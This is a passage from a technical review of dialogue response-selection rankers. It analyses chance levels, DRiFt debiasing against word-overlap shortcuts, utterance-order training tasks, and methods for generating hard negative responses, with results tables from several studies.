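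$$(1-x)\times 0.44$$

This equals 36.2% when $x$ is about 18%. If BERT were ten points better than chance on the other lists, $x$ would have to be about 33%. Short sentences such as "I'm hungry" are common in everyday conversation, and a large database will contain many of them, so either share is conceivable.

The way Han and colleagues chose which scores to report makes this explanation harder to accept. They reported each model's results from the checkpoint (a copy saved during training) that did best on the retrieved candidates. Using the test itself to choose the checkpoint makes the retrieved-candidate score somewhat too high, so we would expect a score below 36.2% on new lists, even further below 44%.

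The choice of checkpoint also affects the other two scores, but the direction is harder to predict. An earlier or later checkpoint might have scored higher than 86.4% on the in-domain test. It might also have scored higher or lower on the adversarial test, since Whang and colleagues found that their models tended to get worse on copied utterances as training went on. All three scores do come from the same trained models, which would not be true if each were taken from its own best checkpoint.

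Another possibility is that the average of 4.4 covers only lists with at least one right response, while the score covers all lists. Chance would then be lower, because nobody can choose correctly from a list without a right response. It would drop to 36.2% if 82% of the lists had a right response. If the share were two thirds, as in the lists that Wu and colleagues retrieved, chance would be 29% and BERT would be about seven points above it.

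The rule for combining the three people's labels could have a similar effect. On Douban, where the majority decided, the judges' agreement was only 0.41 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When judges differ that much, counting every response that any one of them accepts would give a much higher average than counting only those that at least two accept. If the 4.4 came from the lenient rule and the score from the strict one, the two figures would be based on different labels. A misprint would also explain the mismatch.

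The comparison with 44% also assumes that the score is P@1. If it is R_10@1, which gives only partial credit when a list has several right responses, chance is 10% and BERT is far above it. But if every list had four or five right responses, even a perfect model could not score more than 23% on R_10@1. A score of 36.2% would be possible only if the right responses were very unevenly distributed, with many lists containing only one or two and others consisting almost entirely of right responses.

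Counting the right responses in each list would settle most of this. Until someone does, a mismatch between the average and the score seems more likely than a whole group of rankers doing worse than random choice, especially after a selection that favored high scores. The 36.2% is still useful for comparing models on the same lists, since any error in the chance level is the same for all of them. If it is P@1, a user would get a wrong reply 64% of the time, which is poor for a model that scores 86.4% in-domain, whether or not random choice would do better.

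### A second test on real candidates

A larger test on real candidates suggests that rankers trained on random negatives are weak but not worse than chance. *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue* (Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues, 2022) used English conversations between the public and a voice chatbot on Amazon's Alexa. Several components of the chatbot each propose a reply, some from templates and some from language models, and a ranker chooses one. As with a retriever's shortlist, all the candidates are responses to the current conversation. Annotators judged every candidate, marking it appropriate only if it was relevant and did not contradict what the chatbot had said before.

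The test set has 142 conversations with 2,995 right responses and 6,298 wrong ones. At an average of 5.36 candidates per turn, that makes about 1,730 turns. Hedayatnia and colleagues left 309 turns with no right candidate out of the scoring because they assumed that the chatbot always has to say something. They don't report a chance level, but if the omitted turns had the average number of candidates, about 7,640 candidates remain in the scored turns, and chance is about 2,995/7,640, or 39%. Including the omitted turns would lower this estimate to 32%, and the same detail can matter for the Korean figure.

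A BERT ranker trained on one right response per turn and five random negatives from other conversations chose a right response in 48.8% of the scored turns. BERT-FP, a model with high scores on Ubuntu's own test, got 48.6% after training on Ubuntu, and DialogRPT, a ranker trained on Reddit, got 48.1%. All three scores are about ten points above estimated chance. A BERT ranker trained on the annotators' labels got 65.9%, so higher scores are possible on this test.

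This agrees with the main claim of Han and colleagues, that success against random negatives poorly predicts success on the candidates a working system has to rank. It doesn't support the idea that such a ranker is worse than random choice. The two systems get their candidates differently, though. Language models write most of the Alexa candidates for the current conversation, while a retriever returns sentences from other people's conversations, which are more likely to use the wrong tense or confuse the speakers. A ranker could therefore be slightly better than chance on one kind of list and slightly worse on the other.

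A test can use realistic candidates without making the chance level so uncertain. *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection* describes retrieving utterances related to the known right response and then having people remove the acceptable ones. The remaining candidates are similar to the right response, but human judges have confirmed that they are wrong. With one right response and nine such candidates, chance on P@1 would be exactly 10%, as on the in-domain test, and the two scores could be compared directly.

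## Training a model to discount word overlap

Han and colleagues tried two ways of making their Korean ranker rely less on resemblance to the context. They used DRiFt, a debiasing method that removes most of what the ranker could gain during training by counting shared words, and they added training tasks about the order of utterances. Neither method needs extra conversations or labels. Together they raised the score on the seven types of wrong response from 39.4% to 47.2%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

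### A small model that learns the shortcut

*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) introduced DRiFt for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models for that task have a similar weakness to rankers. They tend to accept that "The dog hit a man" follows from "The man hit a dog", because the two sentences use the same words. Han and colleagues tried several debiasing methods on response selection and found DRiFt the most effective, though they report no scores for the others.

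Training has two steps. In the first, a small single-layer model learns to predict whether a response is right from four Jaccard similarities, which measure the share of distinct words that two texts have in common. Two compare the response with the whole context, and two compare it with the last utterance. Each comparison occurs twice because Han and colleagues split the Korean text in two ways, into frequent word fragments and into morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. The model's only inputs are these four numbers, so it can learn to predict correctness only from word overlap.

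In the second step, the main model trains on the same pairs. It is the same kind of BERT cross-encoder as before. For each pair, the small model produces two scores, $b$, for "wrong" and "right", and the main model produces two scores, $d$. Training adds them and turns the sums into probabilities:

$$p_a=\mathrm{softmax}(b+d)$$

Training adjusts the main model until these combined probabilities fit the flags, while the small model stays fixed. At test time, the ranker uses only the main model.

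If $p_b$ and $p_d$ are the probabilities that each model would give on its own, and $y$ is the true label, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{p_b(y)\,p_d(y)}{S},\qquad S=p_b(\text{right})\,p_d(\text{right})+p_b(\text{wrong})\,p_d(\text{wrong})$$

The logarithm of the fraction splits into three terms. The term with $p_b(y)$ has no effect on the main model, because the small model no longer changes. The term with $p_d(y)$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The last term adds $\log S$ to the loss, and $S$ is large when both models assign high probability to the same label. Minimizing the loss therefore discourages the main model from repeating the small model's predictions.

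Adding the scores has the same effect as multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling them, so researchers call this a product of experts. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer developed the same idea independently in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019). *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses it for inference data, and notes that keeping a separate bias model slows training. The slowdown should be slight here, since the small model takes only four numbers as input.

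### What happens to a single training pair

Suppose that a response shares many words with its context, and the small model gives "right" a probability of 0.9. The main model is undecided and gives both labels 0.5. The combined probability of "right" is then

$$p_a(\text{right})=\frac{0.9\times 0.5}{0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 0.5}=0.9$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the main model's score for "right" is this probability minus 1 if the response is right, and the probability itself if it is wrong. Its size determines how strongly the pair changes the main model. The table also includes a response with little word overlap, to which the small model gives 0.1.

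| Training pair | Ordinary training | DRiFt |
|---|---|---|
| High overlap, right | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| High overlap, wrong | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Low overlap, right | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Low overlap, wrong | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Pairs that fit the shortcut have little influence, and exceptions have nine times as much.

If the small model's 0.9 is accurate, nine in ten responses with this much overlap are right. In ordinary training, those nine each raise an undecided main model's score for "right" by 0.5 units and the tenth lowers it by 0.5, for a net rise of 4 units, so the model learns that high overlap means "right". With DRiFt, the nine right responses raise the score by 0.1 each and the wrong one lowers it by 0.9, so the changes cancel out. The main model then gains nothing from overlap and can improve only by finding something else that separates the wrong response from the right ones.

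He and colleagues tested this with an artificial shortcut. They put a label such as "contradiction" at the start of the second sentence in each pair. The label was usually correct in training but random in the test. When it was correct for 90% of the training pairs, ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy compared with training without the shortcut. The models trained with DRiFt never lost more than about 5 points.

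The method assumes that word overlap is unrelated to the other evidence once we know whether a response is right or wrong. Conversations don't quite satisfy this, since a reply that gives sensible advice about a wet laptop will probably mention the laptop or drying it. Clark and colleagues built a dataset that broke the assumption by including a sign of when the shortcut was unreliable. In those cases, the main model learned to work against the shortcut. On average, it assigned a probability of 22.5% to the label the shortcut indicated, whereas an unbiased model would have assigned 33%.

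A ranker could overcorrect in the same way and penalize good replies for reusing the user's words. The Korean results show little sign of this, because the debiased ranker still chooses a repeated utterance over a correct response about three-quarters of the time.

DRiFt also doesn't remove information about overlap from the model. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal vector for two sentences, whether all the words of one occur in the other. The classifier was right 88.8% of the time with ordinary BERT and 91.7% with a BERT model debiased with a product of experts. The debiased model discounts overlap in its output but represents it internally slightly more clearly than ordinary BERT does.

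### Learning the order of utterances

Whang and colleagues argued that judging whether a response fits a context mostly teaches a model to recognize related text, so they added three tasks that the model can learn from unlabeled conversations. Each task uses five consecutive utterances. Dana's conversation about her wet laptop is a shorter example, with the right response, "Then unplug it and let it dry for two days before you try again", as the fourth utterance.

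- **Insertion** removes one utterance, and the model has to find the place where it belongs. If Lee's question "Did you dry it before you turned it on?" is missing, the model should put it after Dana's first message. Every utterance has the same topic, so the model has to learn which one leads to which.
- **Deletion** adds an utterance from another conversation, and the model has to find it. If the addition is "The last train leaves at ten", the change of topic gives it away. The task makes the model compare utterances with each other one by one, but it teaches little about their order.
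- **Search** shuffles all the utterances except the last, and the model has to find the one that came just before it. Here that is Dana's answer that she pressed the power button right away. Lee's question is just as closely related to the final advice, so the model has to learn about time as well as topic.

The model scores each possible position or utterance, and training adds the losses of the three tasks to the response selection loss with equal weight. In the combined version, Han and colleagues use the DRiFt loss for response selection and leave the other three losses unchanged.

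On Ubuntu's ordinary test, deletion alone raised ELECTRA's R_10@1 from 82.6% to 84.8%, more than insertion alone (83.6%) or search alone (83.4%). All three together raised it to 85.4%. But the wrong candidates in this test are random negatives, and the deletion task closely resembles rejecting them. Insertion and search may matter more on the test with a copied utterance, but Whang and colleagues do not report separate results for each task there.

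With all three tasks, the four models' average R_10@1 rose from 25.9% to 37.7% on the copied-utterance test and by only 2 points, to 86.2%, on the ordinary test. The best model, ELECTRA with extra pre-training, reached 43.7% with a copied utterance and 87.5% without one, so it still scored the copy above the right response in at least 43.8% of contexts.

### Four versions of the Korean ranker

Han and colleagues trained each version ten times. The table gives the average P@1 ± the standard deviation across the runs.

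| Training | In-domain test | Adversarial test | Retrieved candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.4 ± 0.5 | 39.4 ± 1.7 | 36.2 ± 0.9 |
| Debiasing | 85.4 ± 0.7 | 43.5 ± 2.3 | 36.5 ± 0.6 |
| Order tasks | 87.5 ± 0.7 | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 38.8 ± 0.6 |
| Both | 87.0 ± 0.7 | 47.2 ± 2.1 | 40.4 ± 0.7 |

Debiasing lowers the in-domain score by one point, as expected, since overlap does help against random negatives. He and colleagues add that the method effectively shrinks the training set, because pairs that the small model predicts well have little influence. When they tried the cruder method of deleting every training pair that a model with hand-picked features got right, BERT's accuracy on ordinary inference data fell from 84.5% to 51.7%. With DRiFt and the same features, accuracy was 81.7%.

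The order tasks more than make up for this loss, so the ranker with both methods does slightly better in-domain than the ordinary one. On the adversarial test, debiasing adds 4.1 points, the order tasks add 3.5, and both together add 7.8. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two methods fix at least some different errors.

Debiasing alone makes no clear difference on retrieved candidates. The gain is 0.3 points, or fewer than two of the test's 549 lists, with a standard error of about 0.34 points from the variation between training runs. When the ranker also trains on the order tasks, debiasing adds 1.6 points, about five standard errors. Han and colleagues describe the two methods as synergistic, and this result supports that description better than the adversarial scores do.

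The combined gain of 4.2 points is much larger than the variation between runs, but it comes from only about 23 lists, so a different sample of conversations could give a noticeably larger or smaller gain. All four scores are below the estimated chance level of 44%.

Han and colleagues take the improvement on retrieved candidates as evidence that resisting adversarial candidates matters in a real system. The results for the individual methods support this less strongly. Debiasing and the order tasks do about equally well on the adversarial test, but only the order tasks improve the choice among retrieved candidates, so which method was more useful could not be judged from the adversarial score alone.

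### Repetition accounts for most of the gain

The adversarial score is an average over seven types of error, and the improvement varies widely among them. The last column gives the number of points each type contributes to the combined gain. For example, accuracy on repetition rises by 27.1 points, and repetition accounts for 400 of the 2,220 choices, so it contributes 4.9 points to the combined gain.

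| Type | Ordinary | Debiasing | Order tasks | Both | Points of the combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 12.9% | 26.2% | 26.2% | 40.0% | 4.9 |
| Negation | 36.1% | 40.6% | 34.5% | 38.5% | 0.5 |
| Tense | 41.8% | 43.0% | 45.3% | 46.9% | 0.4 |
| Subject-object | 55.0% | 56.2% | 61.2% | 63.9% | 1.5 |
| Lexical contradiction | 41.1% | 43.9% | 41.6% | 43.3% | 0.3 |
| Interrogative word | 46.1% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 45.9% | 0.0 |
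| Topic | 50.7% | 51.8% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 0.3 |
| All except repetition | 45.2% | 47.2% | 46.6% | 48.8% | 2.9 |

Repetition accounts for less than a fifth of the test but 63% of the gain. Han and colleagues point out that their small model measures word overlap, which is what makes the ranker score a copied utterance highly. Even with both methods, the ranker chooses the copy 60% of the time. A filter for repeated utterances would prevent nearly all of these errors without training.

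The other six types together rise by 3.6 points, from 45.2% to 48.8%, and remain slightly below chance.

Debiasing for natural language inference shows a similar pattern. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, grouped sentence pairs by the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first. When every word in the second sentence also occurred in the first, BERT correctly classified only 13.3% of the pairs in which the second sentence did not follow from the first. When the overlap was at least 80% but not complete, it correctly classified 83.0% of such pairs. Three debiasing methods, including a product of experts, helped mainly on pairs with full overlap.

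The debiasing methods did little for the opposite error, in which a model rejects a sentence that follows from the first because the two share few words. When less than a fifth of the words overlapped, ordinary BERT recognized only 55.5% of the sentences that followed, and debiased models did about as badly. A ranker could likewise keep rejecting good replies that use none of the context's words, such as "One clip for every package" in the shopping conversation. None of the seven Korean types tests this error separately.

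Apart from repetition, the order tasks seem to help most with subject-object errors, where they add 6.2 points. Speakers usually take turns, so learning the order of utterances may also teach a model who is speaking, though Han and colleagues did not test this explanation. With both methods, subject-object errors are the only type on which the ranker is clearly better than chance. Scores on the five types other than repetition and subject-object rise only from 42.7% to 44.9%.

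Debiasing raises the negation score by 4.5 points, perhaps because some wrong responses also share more words with the context than the right ones do. The order tasks appear to lower that score slightly, and with both methods it is still more than three sampling errors below chance. The score for questions the speakers have already answered does not change.

Topic errors barely improve, although Han and colleagues expected word overlap to capture topic as well. "Bring your umbrella with you" shares hardly any words with a conversation about sunny weather. The small model therefore treats it like any other response with low overlap, and DRiFt would give this wrong response little influence in training. *CURE* (2025) makes a similar point about text classifiers, that editing the words that cause a shortcut doesn't help when a model relies on a concept, which many different words can express.

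### Errors that random negatives hardly ever contain

DRiFt changes how much each training pair counts, but it adds no new pairs. The Korean training set contains about 250,000 random negatives. Some of them share many words with the context because people use phrases like "I'm hungry" or "Did you turn it on?" in many conversations. DRiFt gives these accidental matches more influence, so the ranker can learn that a response with high overlap can still be wrong.

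Random sampling is much less likely to produce a flipped negation. For Dana's context, someone in another conversation would have to have said something like "Then don't unplug it, and let it dry for two days before you try again", and the sampling would have to pair that sentence with this context. Random sampling is also unlikely to produce a question that the speakers have already answered. "Who's so pretty?" is an ordinary sentence, but it illustrates the error only if it is paired with a conversation that has just made the answer clear.

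If one random negative in 10,000 were a flipped negation, the training set would contain 25 of them. Even if each had nine times the influence of an ordinary negative, together they would account for only about 0.1% of the negatives' total influence. The small model also can't pick them out. The flipped version of Lee's advice overlaps with the context about as much as the original, so the small model would rate the two almost equally. DRiFt would give the flipped version no more influence than any other wrong response with the same overlap, and the ranker could reject most of those other responses for some easier reason.

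Evidence from inference data suggests that such exceptions matter even when they are rare. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 strong counterexamples to the overlap shortcut among 393,000 training pairs. In these pairs, the second sentence used only words from the first but did not follow from it. When the researchers removed enough high-overlap counterexamples, most pretrained models fell to about chance on HANS, which tests for errors caused by the shortcut. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop.

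Subtle errors also take more examples to learn. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS, whose sentences come from a few templates, the models quickly reached 100% accuracy. On PAWS, a model must recognize that "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" differ in meaning, and the models had difficulty reaching 90% even with nearly 12,000 training examples. A flipped negation is probably closer to the PAWS case, since a single small word changes the meaning of the whole response.

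Tu and colleagues' results may also help explain why debiasing and the order tasks work well together. Training BERT on related datasets as well raised its PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%, but the score fell back to 38.2% when they removed 228 counterexamples from the main training set. The extra datasets mostly helped the model learn from counterexamples already in that set. In the Korean ranker, debiasing may give the counterexamples more influence while the order tasks help the model generalize from them. The comparison is loose, because Tu and colleagues' extra data had nothing to do with the order of utterances.

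Rajaee and colleagues question how much these exceptions contribute to debiasing. They studied a method that trains a model on all the data and then again on the pairs that are hard for a simpler model. Removing the exceptions from the second round made little difference. But the model had already trained on the full data, so it may have learned from them in the first round.

Newer methods that need no bias model face a similar limit. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) describes how to debias a language model after fine-tuning, without further training or data. The method splits the change that fine-tuning made to the model's weights into components and keeps only the largest, on the hypothesis that the shortcut is mainly in the smaller ones. If that is right, the method cannot work when fine-tuning taught the model only the shortcut.

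If DRiFt's small model predicts every training pair perfectly, the gradient is zero everywhere and the main model learns nothing. In that case, He and colleagues conclude, developers need to collect new examples or alter existing ones.

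## Training with harder wrong responses

A ranker can learn to reject the repeated question in Dana's conversation if its training data includes repeated questions marked as wrong. A hard negative is a wrong training response that resembles a right one. Researchers find hard negatives in existing conversations, make them by editing right responses, or get people or language models to write them. On DailyDialog++, the best of these methods raised a BERT ranker's score on adversarial candidates from 67.4% to 95.4%. But the same annotators wrote the hard negatives and the test candidates in that experiment, so the ranker may partly have learned to recognize how those people write wrong responses.

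### Searching, editing and writing

The easiest way to find harder wrong responses is to search the training corpus with BM25, a refinement of TF-IDF. Gupta and colleagues use the context as the query, remove the known right response, and use the top remaining results as negatives. No one has to write new responses, but the search can only return those already in the corpus.

Semi-hard sampling also picks existing responses, but it compares sentence vectors instead of words. It chooses responses whose similarity scores are fairly high but a margin (0.07 in these experiments) away from the right response's score.

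Rule-based edits turn a right response into a wrong one by swapping pronouns, names or numbers, negating a sentence, or adding noise. For example, the advice to Dana could become "Then don't unplug it". Random sampling almost never produces this kind of negation.

Mask-and-fill, which Gupta and colleagues introduced, changes more of the sentence:

1. Take the right response, an utterance from the context, or a response that a search returned for it.
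2. Blank out at least two stretches of text, which can be words, phrases or whole sentences.
3. Have a version of GPT-2 fill the blanks. This model learned to fill blanks in responses using their own contexts, but now it gets a context from an unrelated conversation.

In their example, a hotel guest's answer to a question about the stay becomes "I enjoyed at lot at the marriage". Because GPT-2 often makes such grammatical errors, they generate up to four versions and use a second model to choose the more fluent ones.

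Their other method, keyword-guided generation, writes a new sentence. A GPT-2 model first learns to write a response from its context and some of its keywords. To make a negative response, the model receives an unrelated conversation and one to three keywords from the target context. Given a conversation about visiting a park and the keyword "license", it wrote "We will bring our license and documents", which doesn't answer someone who asked how long it took to get the license. A variant called Key-sem replaces about half the keywords with related words, such as "holidays" for "Christmas". *Challenging Instances are Worth Learning* (2021) describes a similar method, in which a GPT-2-like dialogue model answers a garbled version of the conversation.

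Lee and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to write wrong responses. Their prompt contains two example conversations, each with five wrong responses that people wrote for DailyDialog++, followed by the target conversation. Each conversation comes with an instruction to write five irrelevant responses that contain keywords from the context. When the researchers replaced "irrelevant" with "negative", GPT-3 wrote responses with negative emotions. Generating wrong responses this way costs about $0.03 per context, roughly a tenth of what it costs to have people write them.

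Lee and colleagues show what most of these methods produce for one conversation. In it, an applicant asks why they failed a job interview and is told that the reason may be a lack of resourcefulness.

| Source | One of its wrong responses |
|---|---|
| Random | Okay, you can have a day off. |
| BM25 | It is tough to accept it, i mean. But can you tell me why? |
| Mask-and-fill | It is hard to tell. Get used to this kind of weather. |
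| Key-sem | No problem. The company will give me the job interview. |
| GPT-3 | You are so resourceful that you can work with people from all over the world. |
| Human | They were resourceful and talented people in our school. |

The BM25 response repeats the applicant's previous utterance word for word. Training on BM25 negatives therefore exposes a ranker to some copied utterances, even though nobody added them deliberately.

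### When the "wrong" response is acceptable

A search for responses that resemble the correct one will sometimes find another correct one. If the training data marks that second response as wrong, it is a false negative, and the ranker learns to give lower scores to it and to similar responses.

Penha and Hauff (2023), in *Do the Findings of Document and Passage Retrieval Generalize...*, found in an Ubuntu conversation a negative that was also a plausible reply. A user asks when the version called Dapper will come out, is told "14 days", and objects that it was supposed to be tonight. The recorded reply is that the first answer was a joke and it will be a couple of hours. The negative chosen by Penha and Hauff's retriever was a warning that Dapper might be delayed, which someone could easily have given as an answer.

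They trained a bi-encoder with ten negatives per context from several sources, then used it to search all the responses in each corpus. The table gives the share of contexts for which the recorded response was among the top ten results. MANtIS comes from Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites and MSDialog from a forum about Microsoft products.

| Source of the negatives | MANtIS | MSDialog | Ubuntu |
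|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.7% | 38.7% | 12.8% |
| BM25, ranks 1–10 | 27.1% | 31.6% | 8.7% |
| Bi-encoder, ranks 1–10 | 14.6% | 30.6% | 5.1% |
| BM25, ranks 91–100 | 25.7% | 35.8% | 12.1% |
| Bi-encoder, ranks 91–100 | 31.6% | 39.7% | 10.7% |

Negatives from the better retriever were less useful for training, which Penha and Hauff attribute to false negatives. They instead use the results ranked 91 to 100, which are still related to the context but less likely to answer it. With the bi-encoder, these negatives beat random ones on two of the three corpora, while BM25 negatives did not beat random ones on any. The test also has false negatives because only the recorded response counts as right, so a retriever that found the warning about a delay would get no credit.

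Semi-hard sampling and rule-based edits reduce the risk of labelling a good response as wrong, but don't remove it. The margin in semi-hard sampling should exclude close paraphrases of the right response, but it can miss good replies that say something quite different. Rule-based edits don't always make a response wrong. For example, changing "Let it dry for two days" to "Let it dry for three days" leaves it just as sensible.

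Mask-and-fill has several safeguards besides the unrelated context. The model can't put the original words back, and the program divides the probability of closely related words by 100. The program also discards very short originals and new versions that are too similar to the original.

For GPT-3, the main safeguard is the examples. Without them, the resulting ranker scored 84.1% on the adversarial test, compared with 92.8% with two examples. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower score to frequent false negatives. They automatically discard output with repeated words or broken numbering, but this check doesn't catch acceptable replies. In their sample output, a speaker who has to prepare for an interview asks "How?", and GPT-3 generates "To be honest man, I don't know what to say" as a wrong response, though a friend might well say that.

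Human writers, with help from reviewers, produced the fewest acceptable responses by mistake. For DailyDialog++, two people checked each adversarial response and removed or rewrote borderline ones, and another person made a final check. Lee and colleagues had three annotators judge 500 responses from each of three sources and found that 1.4% of the human-written responses were acceptable, compared with 2.4% from mask-and-fill and 4.2% from GPT-3.

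Random negatives are sometimes mislabeled too. Sai and colleagues had annotators check 500 of them, and the annotators confirmed only 95% as irrelevant, even though the sampling had avoided short, generic replies. Different people judged the two samples, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but GPT-3's hard negatives don't seem to be mislabeled more often than random ones.

### How much the scores rise

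Lee and colleagues trained BERT cross-encoders on DailyDialog++ with one right response and ten wrong ones per context. Five of the wrong ones were always random negatives, and the other five came from the source listed in the table. Each test list has six candidates, so random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

| Source of the other five negatives | R_6@1, random test | R_6@1, adversarial test |
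|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.5% | 67.4% |
| Semi-hard | 88.1% | 67.2% |
| BM25 | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Key-sem | 86.4% | 84.2% |
| Mask-and-fill | 86.9% | 85.6% |
| GPT-3 | 86.7% | 93.7% |
| Human | 87.0% | 95.4% |

Semi-hard negatives gave the best score on the random test but did not improve the score on the adversarial test. Lee and colleagues suggest that the corpus contained too few suitable responses. These negatives also resembled their contexts less than those from the other methods, with an average similarity of 0.161, compared with 0.207 for mask-and-fill and 0.241 for GPT-3.

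The most useful negatives were the hardest for a ranker trained on random negatives to reject. It gave correct responses an average raw score of 2.8, compared with −0.3 for human-written negatives, −0.6 for GPT-3's, about −1.9 for both mask-and-fill and Key-sem, and −2.7 for random negatives.

With BERT, only BM25 negatives noticeably reduced the score on the random test. With ELECTRA, BM25 negatives lowered it by 4.0 points and GPT-3 negatives by 2.0, while human-written negatives barely changed it. Training with hard negatives can therefore make a ranker worse at rejecting easy wrong responses, but it doesn't always do so.

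Gupta and colleagues had published ranking scores on the same dataset a year earlier, but many of them can't be correct as printed. For a BERT ranker with random negatives, they give an R_6@1 of 0.906 and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.742 on the adversarial test. With one right response among six candidates, the mean reciprocal rank must be at least

$$0.906+\frac{1-0.906}{6}=0.922$$

Swapping the two numbers doesn't fix the problem, because an R_6@1 of 0.742 allows a mean reciprocal rank of at most 0.871. All the paper's BERT and ELECTRA rows for this dataset have the larger number under R_6@1, in both the preprint and the published version. The two metrics are consistent in its poly-encoder rows.

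Their accuracies don't depend on the ranking, so the accuracies are safer to use. Chance accuracy is 50%. The last two columns show how well each model's scores correlate with human ratings of 1,500 responses. These correlations are relevant to what these models have learned.

| Hard negatives for BERT | Accuracy, random test | Accuracy, adversarial test | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
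|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random only) | 89.34% | 77.82% | 0.296 | 0.313 |
| Semi-hard | 89.32% | 79.05% | 0.299 | 0.315 |
| Rule-based edits | 88.60% | 77.23% | 0.324 | 0.388 |
| BM25 | 87.68% | 84.42% | 0.310 | 0.350 |
| Mask-and-fill | 88.32% | 87.45% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Key-sem | 89.31% | 87.02% | 0.382 | 0.401 |
| Human | 88.04% | 91.22% | 0.348 | 0.371 |

The methods rank in a similar order to the one Lee and colleagues found. Human-written negatives help most on the adversarial test, and semi-hard ones barely help.

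### Misleading responses that become the easy ones

After training on human-written negatives, both groups' models do better on the adversarial test than on the random one. People wrote the adversarial responses to be hard to reject, so a model that understood the conversation should find a random response such as "The last train leaves at ten" at least as easy to reject. One explanation is that the adversarial responses share some feature that identifies them as wrong.

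False negatives are another possible explanation. If 5% of random negatives are acceptable replies, about 23% of lists with five random negatives contain at least one false negative. A perfect ranker that chose at random between two acceptable replies would then miss the expected answer in about 11% of lists. With 1.4% false negatives, the rate among the adversarial responses, it would miss in about 3%. The ranker of Lee and colleagues missed 13.0% on the random test and 4.6% on the adversarial one, so false negatives could explain most of the difference.

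Sai and colleagues trained three response scorers on randomly chosen wrong responses, adversarial ones, or both. One was DEB, their BERT model pretrained on Reddit, and the other two were older designs.

| Model | Negatives in training | Accuracy, random test | Accuracy, adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT+DNN | Random | 74.67% | 60.14% |
| | Adversarial | 60.49% | 87.67% |
| | Both | 73.87% | 86.61% |
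| RUBER-Large | Random | 82.35% | 68.94% |
| | Adversarial | 63.99% | 90.49% |
| | Both | 79.91% | 86.54% |
| DEB | Random | 88.29% | 66.75% |
| | Adversarial | 86.24% | 82.04% |
| | Both | 88.67% | 92.65% |

RUBER-Large, trained only on adversarial negatives, rejects the misleading responses well and the unrelated ones badly. Because the two tests have the same right responses, we can calculate how badly. If $f_r$ and $f_a$ are the shares of random and adversarial negatives that the model accepts, then

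$$f_r-f_a=2\times(90.49\%-63.99\%)=53.0\text{ percentage points}$$

RUBER-Large accepts at least 53% of the random negatives. All its fine-tuning negatives were on topic, so fine-tuning did not train it to check the topic. DEB's performance drops much less, perhaps because it learned to recognize a change of subject during pretraining on 727 million Reddit pairs, compared with 20 million for RUBER-Large.

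Training on both random and adversarial negatives fixes most of this, and DEB then gets its best score on each test. It still accepts random negatives 8 percentage points more often than adversarial ones. False negatives could account for at most about 5 of those points.

For BERT+DNN, the gap after training on both is more than 25 points. This model has little information about word order, so it more likely rejects most subtle errors by using a surface feature that distinguishes the annotators' wrong responses from their right ones than by following the conversation.

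DEB also learned from very few examples. Adding 500 adversarial responses, from just 100 contexts, to its training data raised the share of adversarial responses it rejected from 45.6% to 70.85%. It may have improved this quickly by learning a simple cue, or the examples may have made it more likely to reject on-topic responses in general. Sai and colleagues observed that it became slightly worse at accepting correct responses when it had few adversarial examples to train on.

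### Length as a possible clue

One such feature is length. Adversarial responses in DailyDialog++ average 13.8 words, and correct ones average 10.13. Annotators had to include words from the context in the adversarial responses, which may have made them longer.

Sai and colleagues report only the averages, so we can't calculate how well length alone separates right responses from wrong ones. If both sets of lengths were normally distributed with a standard deviation of five words, a rule that accepted every response under 12 words would be right about 64% of the time. On the random test, the same rule would perform close to chance if the random negatives are about as long as the right responses.

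BERT+DNN could easily detect this clue. It keeps only the largest value in each position across BERT's word vectors. The largest of 14 values tends to be higher than the largest of 10, so the result probably contains information about length.

The clue may also have carried over from the prompt examples to GPT-3's negatives. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between the length of the examples and the length of the responses GPT-3 wrote. The examples came from the training part of DailyDialog++, so they had the same authors and instructions as the test's adversarial responses. Mask-and-fill and Key-sem were not given these examples, which may explain part of GPT-3's lead of about eight points over mask-and-fill.

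Using fewer examples doesn't remove the problem. When Lee and colleagues drew all their examples from only nine contexts, the ranker scored 93.8% on the adversarial test, compared with 94.1% with the full pool. GPT-3 needs little human writing, but even a handful of examples could convey the annotators' style.

A classifier given only the word count would show how well length identifies the correct response, and a ranker trained on the responses without their contexts would show how well all such clues do so together. None of these three groups reports either control.

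### Training on one kind and testing on another

If a model learns from wrong responses made one way and also rejects those made another way, it can't be relying only on the style of its training examples. The comparison by Gupta and colleagues includes such a test, because mask-and-fill produced its negatives without using the annotators' adversarial responses. Training on mask-and-fill negatives raised accuracy on the annotators' responses by 9.6 points, 72% of the 13.4 points gained by training on human-written ones. In a manual check of the remaining errors, models trained on mask-and-fill or Key-sem negatives made fewer errors of every type than models trained on random, rule-based or BM25 negatives.

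A model can therefore get most of the gain from human-written negatives without having seen the annotators' style. The remaining 3.8 points could come from better negatives or from their match with the test set. This comparison doesn't entirely rule out length as an explanation, since Gupta and colleagues don't report how long their generated responses are.

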